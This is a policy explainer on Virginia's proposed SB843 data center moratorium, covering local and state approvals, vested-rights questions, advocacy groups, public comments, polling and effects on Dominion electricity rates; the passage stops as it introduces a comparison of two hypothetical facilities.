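# Reactions to Virginia's SB843, the proposed three-year statewide data center moratorium

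## What SB843 would stop and who decides now

SB843 would bar Virginia and its local governments from approving new data centers between 1 July 2027 and 1 July 2030. Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, released the draft on 13 October 2026 and filed the bill jointly with Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William County. The General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, will take it up, along with other proposals for a pause, after the 2027 session opens in January.

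A data center is a large building full of servers, the computers that store data and run websites, business software and AI models. It uses a lot of electricity day and night, needs constant cooling, and has backup generators for power cuts. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) puts the number at more than 680, including planned sites. Many are in Northern Virginia, outside Washington, in Prince William County and especially Loudoun County. Perry's district includes the part of Loudoun known as "data center alley", as Thompson noted in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026).

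### How a data center wins approval

Virginia's counties, cities and towns, which state law calls localities, make most of the decisions. They divide their land into zones and list what an owner may build in each. If the zoning does not allow a data center on a parcel, the developer can ask for a rezoning, which changes what anyone may build there. In some zones the developer can instead ask for a special exception (some localities call it a special use permit), which is permission for one case, usually with conditions. The planning commission holds a hearing and gives advice, and then the elected governing board, which in a county is the board of supervisors, votes to approve or reject the request.

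Where the zoning already allows data centers, the project is by-right and the board has no vote on it. The developer goes straight to the site plan, a detailed layout of buildings, roads, drainage and utilities that some localities call a plan of development. Staff usually approve the site plan and have little discretion to refuse one that meets the written rules. Projects approved through a rezoning or special exception also need a site plan. The last step is the building permit, for which a local building official checks the construction drawings against the statewide building code.

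Two state agencies are involved. The Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issues air and water permits, including air permits for backup generators. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) regulates electric utilities and their rates, and a utility needs a certificate from the SCC before building a high-voltage transmission line. The utility handles interconnection, which means connecting the new customer to the grid. It doesn't need a separate state ruling for an ordinary connection to existing lines.

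Nobody in this sequence has the job of deciding whether the grid can carry the next data center on top of all the others. Delegate Josh Thomas of Prince William County tried to give that job to the SCC. According to Royal Examiner (2026), his House Bill 155 would have had the commission check that there was enough energy and transmission capacity for each new user above 25 megawatts, a size that most data centers exceed. A similar bill had failed in 2025. Thomas argued that the state needed "an adult in the room" (Cardinal News, *New governor could see new versions of old bills*, 2026). The Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental coalition, makes the same complaint about localities, writing in *Bill of the Day* (2026, last updated in May) that they keep approving projects without considering their cumulative impacts.

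Localities have limited power to fill the gap because Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state has granted it. According to Prince William County's summary (2026), HB1112, a bill from early 2026, would have allowed local governments to consider the harm that data centers do to the electricity grid when they write their zoning rules. A county in a state with broader local powers might not need that permission. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a law firm's survey of the Washington region, contrasts Virginia with Maryland, where counties have home rule, a general grant of authority over their own affairs. Montgomery County, Maryland, used an executive order in June 2026 to pause new data center permit applications for six months.

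Dillon's Rule also helps explain why SB843 can apply statewide. Localities get their zoning powers from the General Assembly, so it can suspend part of those powers everywhere at once, including in counties that want more data centers.

### What the bill covers

Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026), which relays a report by Loudoun Now, gives the fullest summary of SB843. The bill would stop localities from approving any data center application that requires a rezoning, special exception, special use permit or site plan. Scott (2026), in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*, adds plans of development to that list. The bill would also stop state agencies from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other approval" for a data center's development, siting, electric distribution service, interconnection,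 on-site generation or related services. Scott writes that this ban covers the SCC, the DEQ and every other state agency.

| Approval | Who gives it now | Would SB843 stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Governing board, by vote | Yes |
| Special exception or special use permit | Governing board, by vote | Yes |
| Site plan or plan of development | Usually local staff | Yes |
| Building permit | Local building official | Probably not |
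| Air permit for backup generators | DEQ | Yes |
| Certificate for a new high-voltage line | SCC | Yes if the line serves only data centers; otherwise doubtful |
| Hookup to existing power lines | The electric utility | Unclear |

SB843 probably leaves building permits alone, though a committee could add them. This matters to developers with approved site plans, who could keep building through the moratorium if permits are exempt but could lose three years at the last local step if they are not. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that the bill would block localities, the DEQ and the SCC from approving "any data center building permits", but that is probably loose wording, since neither the DEQ nor the SCC issues building permits. The two accounts that list the local approvals one by one, Potomac Local News and Scott, both leave building permits out. The House's moratorium bill of early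 2026, HB1515, also omitted them. Virginia General Assembly's *Siting of data centers; temporary moratorium* names only rezonings, special exceptions, special use permits, site plans and plans of development.

The clauses on electricity would give the bill much of its force, because a data center cannot run without power. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported, however, that the ban on distribution lines, on-site power and related projects applies to those that "solely serve data centers". Distribution lines are the lower-voltage lines that bring power from a substation to a customer. The ban would cover a line to one data center campus, but not a regional transmission line that also carries power to homes and shops, even if data centers are the reason for building it. Residents along the route of such a transmission line might still see it built.

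The bill covers on-site generation because a ban on grid connections alone would push more developers to install their own gas turbines or fuel cells, which they can already do when they face a long wait for grid power. As reported, the bill would also cover data centers' emergency generators. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) likewise describes the bill as covering "related energy infrastructure" as well as the data centers themselves.

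Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott mentions an exemption, a minimum size or a definition of "data center". The definition will matter, for instance, to a hospital or university that wants a large server building of its own. HB1515 borrowed its definition from § 58.1-3506 of the Virginia Code, a section on local property taxes, as did another 2026 bill on where data centers may be built. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, paraphrases that definition as facilities that house computer systems and associated components. If SB843 uses it too, the bill would cover much more than the giant campuses that prompted it, unless an amendment adds a threshold like the 25 megawatts in Thomas's bill. It is also unclear whether SB843 would cover expansions. HB1515 used the phrase "a new data center", and a developer adding a fourth building to a campus of three would surely argue that the campus is not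 new.

Virginia's laws ordinarily take effect on 1 July after a regular session. An earlier start would need an emergency clause and the votes of four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber. The moratorium would expire on 1 July 2030 without a further vote. HB1515's ban would have lifted early once utilities had met all pending data center connection requests. The summaries of SB843 include no such provision.

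### Three projects on 1 July 2027

SB843 as reported forbids approvals from its start date onward and does not cancel earlier ones. A developer in Loudoun could therefore still build if it already had its rezoning, its site plan, and every permit and certificate the project needs from the DEQ and the SCC. Many projects, however, win their local approvals first and settle power and generators later. A project that still lacked its air permit on 1 July could put up walls and install servers, but the DEQ could not approve its generators until 2030. A redesign could cause similar trouble if it needed a new site plan approval.

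SB843 would stop any by-right project without an approved site plan, because staff would have no power to approve one. The bill changes the most for these projects, since no elected official votes on them today. A county board that dislikes a by-right project can change the zoning for future projects, but it cannot reject that one. Krishnan (2026), in *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*, reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger's September 2026 plan would end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 megawatts. Under that plan, the board could still approve them.

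The hardest case is a developer who has won a rezoning for a data center, perhaps after two years of hearings, but has not finished the site plan. Under SB843, staff could not approve that plan after 30 June 2027. The developer's lawyers would immediately invoke vested rights, the principle that an owner who has relied on a government's permission may keep that permission when the rules change.

Virginia has written this principle into § 15.2-2307 of its Code. An owner's right to a land use vests when the owner benefits from a "significant affirmative governmental act", still in effect, that allows a specific project, has relied on that act in good faith, and has taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial sums in diligent pursuit of the project. Qualifying acts include a rezoning for a specific use, a special exception with conditions and an approved site plan. Many by-right owners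 have only general zoning that permits data centers, which gives them a weaker claim, though a written ruling from the zoning administrator that a particular use is allowed can also qualify.

So the developer with the rezoning has a good claim to a vested right, but that right may not block SB843. Section 15.2-2307 protects the owner from later amendments to a zoning ordinance, which is local law. SB843 would be a state statute, and the legislature that wrote the vesting rule is free to make exceptions to it. The land would also stay zoned for a data center throughout the moratorium, and the site plan could go forward in July 2030. A court might well conclude that the owner still had the right and only had to wait to use it.

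An owner could also claim that the wait amounts to a taking, a loss of property rights for which the Constitution requires payment. The nearest precedent slightly favors the state. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking and said courts should weigh the facts of each case. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and SB843's would last 36 months. But SB843 would block only data centers, so the owner could still build a warehouse or sell to someone who would.

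### The race to get approved first

This gives developers a strong reason to get approvals before the bill takes effect. They have eight and a half months between its release and its start date, and every approval granted in that time counts. The cut-off is also unusually strict. A 2026 bill to confine data centers to industrial land, Virginia General Assembly's *Siting of data centers; property zoned for industrial use*, applied only to applications submitted on or after 1 July 2026, so anyone who had filed before then could proceed under the older rules. SB843 as reported contains no such allowance, so an application filed in January 2027 and still under review on 1 July would be blocked.

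A cut-off by filing date leads developers to rush in applications, while one by approval date puts the pressure on county staff and boards and gives them some control over which projects get through. A board that wants the tax revenue can schedule its hearings for the spring, and one that doesn't want the project can delay its decision past the cut-off, within whatever deadlines the law sets. Developers who own land with the right zoning and already have engineers drawing the site plan are best placed to benefit. Those who still need a rezoning have much less chance.

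The bill is meant to slow approvals, but it could speed them up for most of a year, even if it never passes, because developers must decide whether to hurry before they know how the vote will go. The size of this effect is hard to judge because developers in a booming market were already hurrying, and engineering, financing and the wait for grid power limit how much faster they can go.

There could also be a rush when the moratorium ends. The reported ban is on approving applications. HB1515's wording was "grant final approval", and if SB843 works the same way, staff could keep accepting and reviewing plans throughout the three years. By June 2030, a county might have many plans ready to approve.

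### Why the sponsors want a pause

Perry argues that Virginia cannot "keep rubber-stamping new data centers" when it cannot manage those it already has. "This billion-dollar industry has grown unchecked and without guardrails for years," she said in a statement carried by Potomac Local News. She cited rising electric bills and transmission lines that threaten homes, schools, churches and farms. The three-year moratorium is meant to give the state time to develop a plan for the grid, transmission lines and the costs that fall on households and businesses that pay electric bills.

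The statement fits some parts of the bill better than others. "Rubber-stamping" is an unfriendly but fair description of by-right approval, which the bill would stop. The statement fits less well on transmission lines, because the bill covers only projects that exclusively serve data centers. It fits least well on the plan, since neither Potomac Local News nor Scott reports a clause that tells any agency to write one or says what happens if none does. If the pause ended without a plan, Virginia would return to its present rules in July 2030 with three years of postponed demand.

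Perry did not always want to halt approvals. Cardinal News' *Bipartisan legislative effort seeks to regulate data center construction in Virginia* (2025) reported that in January 2025 she and Roem joined a bipartisan group of House members to present a set of data center bills. In Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*, apparently an account of the same event, Perry says that her goal is not to stop future development and speaks of balancing economic opportunity with fairness for ratepayers. She told reporters that legislators had put off every data center bill the year before to wait for a study, and that they had a duty to act now that they had it. According to *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia’s data center growth*, an article on Delegate Rip Sullivan's website, her own bill would have directed the SCC to ensure that ratepayers did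 not bear the cost of new energy infrastructure for the industry.

The complaint that the industry has "grown unchecked" appears in both years, almost word for word, but the remedy changed. In its 2026 session, the legislature considered 61 data center bills, by MultiState's count, sent 15 to the governor and held 46 over to 2027. That record can be read as evidence that ordinary regulation has begun to work or that it is too slow. It also weakens one part of Perry's argument. In January 2025 she could say that there were "no laws to reform", but by the autumn of 2026 the legislature had passed some.

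No public statement by Roem on SB843 has surfaced. Roem's earlier work on data centers was mainly about location. SB94, in the 2026 session, would have allowed them only on land zoned for industry, according to Prince William County's summary, but would not have limited their number.

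## Residents and environmental groups

Residents and environmental groups are the most active supporters of a data center moratorium, though most of their public statements call for a pause in general, not for SB843. On 24 October 2026, eleven days after Perry released the bill, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium, citing rising energy costs and environmental concerns (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*, for the television station WTVR).

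At a second event, on 11 November in Hanover County, just north of Richmond, representatives of more than a dozen groups stood outside the local humane society, a few hundred feet from a very large data center under construction. The project was by-right, with no public hearing (Heckt, 2026, *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*). Blair St. Ledger-Olson of the Virginia League of Conservation Voters complained that the industry "breaks ground before we're able to fight back". The groups call themselves Pause to Protect (Graham, 2026, *Pause to Protect coalition calls for moratorium on data center construction*). They came from well beyond the Richmond area. Kathryn Hatam, for example, is from Botetourt County, in the mountains near Roanoke, and belongs to the Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance (Kutner, 2026, *Virginia environmental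 groups ask for data center pause*).

The coalition wants the state to halt new data center permits and grid connections until stricter rules on water, energy infrastructure and siting are in force. It also wants more disclosure about how companies build and run data centers, protection for neighbors and drinking water, cleaner power, and an assurance that other customers won't pay for the industry's power lines and plants.

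SB843 would give the groups only part of what they want. Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County said at the Hanover event that "the pause needs to happen now", but Perry's bill would take effect more than seven months later. The groups also want the pause to last until the new rules exist, whereas SB843's has a fixed end date and could end before anyone wrote the rules or continue after lawmakers had passed them.

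Some finished data centers in Northern Virginia are still waiting for electricity. A ban on all new connections would keep them waiting, while SB843 might still let a utility connect them to existing lines. None of the groups in this section appears to have publicly endorsed SB843 by name, and calling for a pause does not amount to endorsing the bill.

### Rules first or a pause first

For years the main campaign was for permanent rules. The Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition has more than 50 members, including nonprofits, community groups and homeowners' associations. One of its lead organizers is the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group based in Warrenton, west of Washington. The coalition's program, set out in Piedmont Environmental Council's *Four Pillars of Data Center Reform*, has four demands:

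- Data centers would have to report their energy use, water use and emissions.
- The state would review the regional effects of large projects, in addition to the local review.
- Homes and other businesses would not pay for energy infrastructure that the industry needs.
- The sales tax exemption for data center equipment would depend on much higher clean energy and efficiency standards.

A moratorium is not among them. About 200 people came to the coalition's lobby day on 9 February 2026, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center reformers converge on Richmond as Virginia awaits GA action*. The council's own account, *General Assembly Leadership Appears Once Again Unwilling to Advance Data Center Reform* (2026), says they met with more than 80 legislative offices and that Roem was one of the speakers.

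In the same session, the council also backed a pause by supporting HB1515, which later failed. Writing for the council, Julie Bolthouse called the measure "a pro-orderly development bill" and denied that it was against data centers. She pointed to the queue for power at Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, where 47 gigawatts of requests were waiting and some customers faced a seven-year wait while newcomers looked for sites along planned transmission lines. Virginia Conservation Network also took both positions, listing HB1515 as one of 18 data center bills it supported that session.

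Most of these groups want both rules and a pause, but they disagree about which should come first.

The 2026 session moved several groups toward supporting the moratorium. Governor Spanberger signed seven of the bills on Virginia Conservation Network's list, including requirements for noise studies and limits on some backup generators. The bills closest to the coalition's main demands failed. They would have created a state review of large projects, tied the tax exemption to clean energy, and directed the SCC to consider the transmission costs that data centers cause. Perry sponsored one of the bills on transmission costs.

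During the budget talks that followed, some lawmakers proposed a commission to study the issue. The CCAN Action Fund, the political arm of a regional climate group, rejected the idea in *Too Fast and Furious* and demanded an immediate halt to approvals, permits and grid connections. In June the Virginia League of Conservation Voters called on Spanberger to pause all permitting herself.

Jay Ford, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's Virginia policy manager, said in Hanover that the foundation did not support a moratorium during the last session. It has since joined the call for one, in a year of severe drought and growing concern about the water that data centers use for cooling. The Sierra Club, by contrast, is among the groups that Heckt says have tried for years to slow the industry.

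The sharpest disagreement now is with the governor. Some of the groups in Hanover had stood beside Spanberger in September when she presented her plan, and they share several of its aims, such as a ban on nondisclosure agreements and stronger protection for air and water. But several leading groups criticized the plan because data center approvals would continue while lawmakers debate it. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents environmental groups in court, similarly criticized the utility reforms already before the SCC as "slow" and "incomplete."

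The best argument for pausing first is that approvals are hard to undo. A data center approved next spring could run for decades and may well be exempt from any siting rules lawmakers pass later. A pause also gives developers a reason to accept new rules, because they would want it to end.

But a pause would do nothing about the data centers already running, which Heckt puts at more than 400. Residents who are mainly worried about their electric bills or noise from a nearby data center would gain more from permanent rules on costs or noise that cover existing sites. A pause would also delay well-sited projects that use clean power along with bad ones. And the groups would have to win the rules they want separately, before SB843's pause ended.

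### The comments on HB1515

Residents' comments on HB1515 are the best record of their objections to data centers. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB1515* contains 61 entries from early 2026. Two are about other subjects, and none opposes the bill.

That unanimity doesn't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to comment on a bill, and those who feel threatened are far more likely to do so. Of the 61 entries, 21 came from one county, Goochland, west of Richmond. One person there commented twice, and two others sent nearly identical text.

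Goochland residents had a particular reason to write, because their county had created a "technology overlay district", an area where it would welcome data centers. The county announced the plan in July 2025, and the supervisors approved it that November. One couple, who had bought a new home beside the land four months before the announcement, wrote that a developer now wanted to add 900 acres to the district for a campus of eight buildings next door. Another newcomer, who had moved into a community for people over 55, wrote that she would have reconsidered buying there if anyone had told her. SB843 would delay any project in the district that still needed local approval, but it would not undo the district itself.

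Electricity is by far the most common subject. About 40 comments mention power supply, the grid or electric bills, as might be expected for a bill that tied the pause to the utilities' backlog. A commenter from Stafford pointed out that utilities had asked residents to save power during the winter's cold spells, and asked what would happen in a hot summer. The same commenter worried that customers would keep paying for new plants and lines if the industry shrank.

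Fourteen comments mention water. Two came from the Roanoke area, where Google plans a data center in Botetourt County. A parent there wrote that her ten-year-old daughter had spoken against the project, which would draw on Carvins Cove, a drinking water reservoir. Others from the area were angrier about secrecy. Ben Verschoor of the Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance wrote that the county board had spent a year and a half on the deal without public input.

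Eight comments mention noise and six mention property values. All six came from Goochland, where the data centers were still only planned, so the writers feared a loss they could not yet have measured. None gave sale prices. Complaints about land are more varied and include the loss of farms, damage to historic sites and industrial buildings beside new subdivisions.

Transmission lines feature heavily in Perry's case for SB843, but commenters rarely describe them as a nuisance. Only one clearly objects to their location, complaining of lines beside elementary schools. This is probably because lines mainly bother people who live along their routes, and few of those people seem to have written in.

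Many of these residents would be satisfied with less than a statewide moratorium. Some asked only that data centers stay away from homes, and one suggested building them along interstate highways near existing power lines. A permanent siting rule could meet these requests without stopping projects elsewhere. Others doubted that any local rule would help because they believed their county supervisors had stopped listening. For them, a statewide ban has the advantage of temporarily taking the decision away from the county.

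### What voters tell pollsters

Polls reach people who would never write to a legislator. All of those below predate SB843, and none asked about a three-year moratorium.

Only one of the polls included a question about a pause. Public Policy Polling conducted it in June 2026 for the Virginia League of Conservation Voters, which published the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Majority of Virginians Want More Oversight* (2026). According to the league's summary, 71% of respondents said construction should pause if lawmakers decide to study what is needed to protect ratepayers and the environment.

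The condition matters because another question in the same poll concerned a six-month study, and SB843's pause would last six times as long. The league also wants a pause. Its poll is decent evidence that voters would accept a short halt with a clear purpose, but much weaker evidence that they would accept three years without approvals and any resulting loss of jobs and tax revenue.

The closest question in a university poll produced a much more even split. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) polled registered voters from 9 to 22 January 2026 and asked how the state should respond to the strain on the grid. According to the VCU Wilder School's *Virginians show concern over state of Democracy* (2026), 46% would let data centers grow if companies added power generation or cut their use at times of high demand, while 41% preferred stronger limits on new data centers until there was enough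 power. The second answer resembles HB1515 more than SB843. The gap between the two answers could be due to chance, but together they account for 87% of voters, so few wanted to leave things as they were.

Support for building data centers close to home fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll cited in *Memo* (2026) by the environmental group Stand.earth. *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026), from the news digest Development Docket, reports a sample of 1,101 registered voters and a 44-point drop among Democrats. These figures don't show support for a moratorium, since a voter can oppose a nearby data center and still be happy for another county to have it.

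Poll responses are most consistent on taxes. In four polls, roughly two-thirds or more of respondents opposed tax breaks for data centers. Stand.earth commissioned one of these polls, and Hart Research conducted another for the advocacy group Clean Virginia, *Recent statewide survey on proposal to end data center tax breaks* (2026). The other two had no advocacy sponsor. They are the Post-Schar poll, reported in The Spokesman-Review, and VCU's summer poll, reported in VCU News' *Voters question Virginia’s direction and oppose sales tax exemption for data centers* (2026).

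| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCU, January 2026 (VCU Wilder School) | Registered voters | How to respond to demand on the grid | 46% growth with power requirements; 41% stronger limits until supply is sufficient |
| Hart Research for Clean Virginia, 26–30 March 2026 (Hart Research) | 600 likely voters, ±4.0 points | Yearly tax breaks for data centers | 65% oppose |
| Washington Post-Schar School, spring 2026 (The Spokesman-Review) | 1,101 registered voters | Sales tax exemption | 67% end it; 26% continue it |
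| Morning Consult for Stand.earth, April 2026 (Stand.earth) | 801 registered voters | Sales tax exemption | 80% oppose |
| Public Policy Polling for the league, 18–19 June 2026 (Virginia League of Conservation Voters) | 687 registered voters, ±3.7 points | Pausing construction if lawmakers study safeguards | 71% in favor |
| Same poll | Same | A large data center in the respondent's community | 65% would oppose |
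| VCU, summer 2026 (VCU News) | Registered voters | Sales tax exemption | 72% oppose |
| Same poll | Same | Extra fees to offset electricity demand | 81% in favor |

These figures support the reform coalition's permanent rules at least as much as a pause. More voters wanted data centers to pay extra fees in VCU's summer poll than wanted a conditional pause in the league's poll, and 69% of Republicans supported the fees. In Stand.earth's poll, 52% said they would be more inclined to back a local data center if it ran entirely on renewable energy, without diesel generators or other fossil fuels on site.

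### Landowners and others who would lose from a pause

Not every resident necessarily wants a pause, even though the HB1515 comments include no opponents. In an earlier VCU poll, apparently from 2025, 46% of adults agreed that Virginia should allow more data centers and 39% were opposed, according to the VCU Wilder School. People with incomes under $35,000 were more likely to support expansion than people who earned more. They may put more weight on jobs and local services, or be less likely to own a house beside a proposed site.

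Landowners who hope to sell have the most direct stake. Virginia Conservation Network lists "inflating land prices" among the harms that data centers cause. Higher prices do hurt families trying to buy a farm, but they may also bring a farmer close to retirement the best offer the land will ever get.

The best-known sellers are a group of landowners along Pageland Lane in Prince William County, who asked the county in 2021 to open their land to data centers. Their plan grew to about 2,100 acres and became known as the Digital Gateway. Some argued that high-voltage lines had already spoiled the area for country living. Schlossberg's coalition fought them. The dispute concerned one project and predates SB843 by five years, but it set neighbors against each other, and a statewide pause could do the same.

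A moratorium would hurt these owners mainly by delaying sales. Developers often sign a contract that lets them withdraw if the county refuses the rezoning, and they pay most of the price only after approval. If no county could approve anything before July 2030, many buyers would ask for an extension or a lower price, and some would withdraw. Owners who lost a buyer could sell the land for another use, probably for less. Those who could wait might lose little, or even gain if buyers all came back at once. Owners who are old, ill or in debt and have counted on the sale would be hurt most.

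One Goochland commenter reversed this argument, writing that where power is not available, approvals give landowners "false hopes" and keep them from finding another use for the property. He has a point about land that faces a wait of several years for electricity, since a buyer there may never close the deal. His argument is weaker for an owner beside a substation with spare capacity, who could sell now and would have to wait only because of the bill.

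## Whether a pause would ease power bills and the grid

SB843 would probably have little effect on electric bills before 2030, because a data center approved just before the cut-off would not draw power until about then. In the early 2030s, it might save a typical household a few dollars a month. Supporters of a pause say data centers push up everyone's bills, and opponents reply that data centers pay for the power they use. Both can be true because of how utilities set rates.

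### How one customer raises another's bill

Power plants are the simplest case. Suppose a utility supplies 100 units of power at an average cost of $50 each, and a new data center needs 20 more units, which will have to come from new plants at $80 each. The utility's total cost rises from $5,000 to $6,600. If everyone pays the average, the price rises to $55 per unit. The data center then pays $1,100 for power that added $1,600 to the utility's costs, and the other customers pay the remaining $500.

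The same arithmetic can lower bills. If the utility has spare plants and lines, the extra power costs less than the average and the price falls for everyone. Dominion, which serves most of Virginia's data centers, has little spare capacity. Actual rates also differ from the average because the SCC divides costs among classes of customers, largely by how much power each class uses when demand is high. As data centers grow, they also take on a larger share of existing costs, which offsets some of the harm to households.

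Transmission costs work in a similar way. A utility can charge a single campus for a line that serves only that campus, but all customers share the cost of strengthening the wider network. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, puts the cost of the projects planned for Virginia in 2025 at about $7.16 billion in its *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Some of that money would go to replacing old equipment or serving other customers, so data centers don't account for all of it.

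PJM also runs a capacity market, which pays power plant owners to commit to being available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price by auction, and every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive one needed. Extra demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity that utilities buy. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024. It hit PJM's price caps in the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28, at $329.17 and $333.44. The 2027/28 price equals about $122,000 per megawatt per year.

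Dominion's customers are partly protected from the high price because the company owns power plants that earn it. They still pay that price for whatever those plants can't supply, and this shortfall grows as data centers add demand. In 2025 Dominion asked to recover its capacity purchases through the fuel charge instead of its base rates. The SCC refused, noting that the switch would change when customers paid but not how much.

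The price cap reduces the effect a pause would have on prices. PJM calculated that the 2027/28 price would have reached about $530 without the cap. A modest drop in demand would therefore have left the price at the cap, although it would have made a power shortage less likely.

### JLARC's estimate and what a delay is worth

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's research agency, published the main study of these costs in December 2024. Its consultants modelled what would happen if utilities met all the demand from new data centers, if they met half of it, and if no new data centers were built. If utilities met all the demand, Virginia's electricity use would double within about ten years and be 183% higher by 2040, compared with 15% higher if no new data centers were built. JLARC thought it would be very difficult to build enough power plants and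 lines to meet all the demand, and hard to build enough to meet even half.

JLARC found that data centers were paying their full share of costs under the rates then in effect. It still expected new power plants and power lines to add $14 to $37 to a typical Dominion household's monthly bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

If the increase built up evenly from 2025 to 2040, a three-year delay could save a household roughly $3 to $7 a month, or about 2% to 5% of a typical bill today. A household would save that much only if the pause held back all growth for three years, which SB843 would not do. The saving would also shrink after 2030 if developers made up for lost time. But JLARC finished its work before the two auctions that hit the price cap, so it may have underestimated what each new data center costs everyone else.

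### Bills and demand since then

A typical Dominion household, using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, paid $149.92 in July 2025. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued that November, approved increases of about $11.24 a month for 2026 and another $2.36 for 2027. Dominion had asked for $14.73 and $4.84. Many members of the public told the commission that the request was mainly meant to subsidize data centers. The commissioners wrote that they try to divide costs properly among customers, and noted that Dominion also faced higher prices for materials and labor.

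SB843 could not undo those increases or affect the $1 billion in past fuel costs that Dominion's customers will repay through bonds. The SCC approved the repayment plan in September 2026, as Locke (2026) reported in *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*.

Dominion expects much larger increases later. Its long-term plan, filed in October 2026, projects that bills could rise by more than $100, presumably per month, over 20 years (Locke (2026), *Data center demand surges*). This figure isn't comparable with JLARC's, which covers only the cost of new plants and lines. The plan calls for nearly 9,000 megawatts of new gas plants, more than all of Dominion's current gas plants in Virginia combined (Marcellus Drilling News (2026), *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown*). In December the company proposed 2,800 megawatts of solar and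 storage, its largest such proposal so far (Heckt (2026), *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects*).

By October 2025 Dominion had connected 450 data centers, which bought more than a quarter of the power it sold in Virginia, its chief executive, Bob Blue, said in remarks reported by S&P Global (2025). Dominion expects demand in its territory to grow by 5.4% a year over the next ten years, or about 70% in total, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. PJM expects growth of 3.6% a year across its whole region through 2036. Growth within Virginia is very uneven, and PJM expects no growth in summer peak demand in at least one of the state's transmission zones.

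Data center capacity under contract with Dominion rose from about 40 gigawatts in December 2024 to 47 in mid-2025. By 30 October 2026 it was 54.9 gigawatts, of which more than 12 had reached the final stage, an electric service agreement (DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack (2026)) gives a larger figure of 70 gigawatts, which probably includes requests that were not yet under contract. That is nearly three times the most power Dominion's customers have ever used at once.

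These totals greatly overstate the power that data centers will use. Blackwell (2026), the head of Dominion's data center practice, explained why in a letter to PJM that January. Of the 47 gigawatts under contract in July 2025, 30.1 were only in the engineering stage, where the customer has paid a $250,000 deposit and can still withdraw. Another 7.1 were in the construction stage, and 9.8 had service agreements. Dominion's data center customers used only about 4 gigawatts at the 2025 peak, and the company forecasts 16.6 by 2046.

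Even a fourfold increase would be very hard for the grid to handle. But Dominion earns a return on the plants and lines it builds, currently set at 9.8% on shareholders' money, so it has a financial reason to forecast growth. In its November 2025 order, the SCC did not simply accept Dominion's forecasts. It counted only data center costs and revenues backed by signed service agreements or by signed or pending construction agreements. A new law, HB892, also requires an investigation into whether utilities exaggerate future demand.

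### What large customers have to pay

The same SCC order created a separate rate class, GS-5, for Dominion customers that have a demand of at least 25 megawatts and use power at a steadily high rate, as most large data centers do. It starts on 1 January 2027, six months before SB843's moratorium would begin. These customers must sign 14-year contracts, which include up to four years to build up their use. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contracted for, and at least 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less.

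Under GS-5, a developer that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40 would pay for lines as if it used 85 and for power plants as if it used 60. Without such a rule, Dominion might build for the full 100 and leave its other customers to pay for the unused part. GS-5 deals well with the risk that the boom will end early.

GS-5 offers less protection if the boom continues. A data center that uses everything it reserved will easily meet its minimum payments but can still raise the average cost of power, as in the example of the 20 extra units. Minimum payments don't lower PJM's auction prices either. GS-5 also leaves out data centers below 25 megawatts and customers of other utilities, such as the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which has a substation near Google's data centers in Ashburn and relies on Dominion's transmission lines.

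The SCC closed part of this gap on 31 July 2026 by ruling that data centers must contribute to the cost of the substations and transmission lines built to serve them (DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). It did not decide whether they should also contribute to the cost of the shared network that feeds those local lines, but said it might consider this in a later case.

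MultiState reports that 2026 legislation also shifts energy costs toward high-demand users, and the October 2026 state energy plan would hold data centers responsible for the grid costs they add (Thrasher (2026), in *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs*).

The new rules address only part of Perry's concern about costs. They protect households from paying for equipment built for customers who leave or never arrive, but not yet from the shared costs of regional lines, the subject of Perry's defeated 2026 bill, or from higher prices for power and capacity. The SCC could settle the question of regional lines without a moratorium. Its next full review of Dominion's rates is due in 2027, when it will have some early experience with GS-5.

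### Two facilities, three years apart

Two hypothetical data centers, identical except for timing, illustrate what the pause would change. The first gets its last local approval in June 2027 and has all its state permits before the moratorium begins, while the second has to wait until July 2030.

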